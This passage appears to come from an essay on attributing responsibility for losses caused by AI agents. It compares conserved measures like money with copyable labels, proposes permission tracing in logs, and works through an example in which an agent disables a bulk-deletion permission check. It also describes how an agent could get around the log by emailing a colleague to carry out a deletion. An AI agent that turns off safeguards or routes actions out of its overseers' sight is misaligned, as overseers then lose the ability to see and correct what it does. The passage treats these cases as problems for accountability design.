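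Copying also means that labels aren't conserved, so they can't be used to measure how much each agent did. Money is conserved. A $50 refund leaves one account and arrives in another, and the amounts that several agents pay out add up to the total that has left the company. Unlike the but-for penalties for the server, penalties on those amounts would not add up to 60 times the loss. Disk space is also conserved, but it is a poor measure of harm, because a customer list might take up 2 megabytes and a useless cache 40 gigabytes.

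Tracing data would miss the disabled permission check, because nothing the agent wrote went into the script's command, but tracing permissions could find it. Each time the system carries out a command, it could record which checks it ran, which it skipped, and who last changed each setting. The entry for 14:00 would then show that the system skipped the check on bulk deletions because the agent had turned it off at 10:00. The entry would be the same if a second agent had been about to turn the check off at 10:05. In that case, the loss would not have depended on the first agent, and the first agent would not have produced it in Hall's sense.

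The same record would list the agent even if the check had been broken all along and would have refused nothing. It would also list the administrator who gave the contractor an account and everyone else whose settings allowed the command. Somebody would still have to decide which of those people and agents had done anything wrong.

An agent could also act through a channel that the log doesn't cover. If it emails a colleague asking them to delete the archive, and they do, the log records the deletion under the colleague's name. As with Mary and Peter, the log can show that the message arrived, but not whether the colleague acted because of it.
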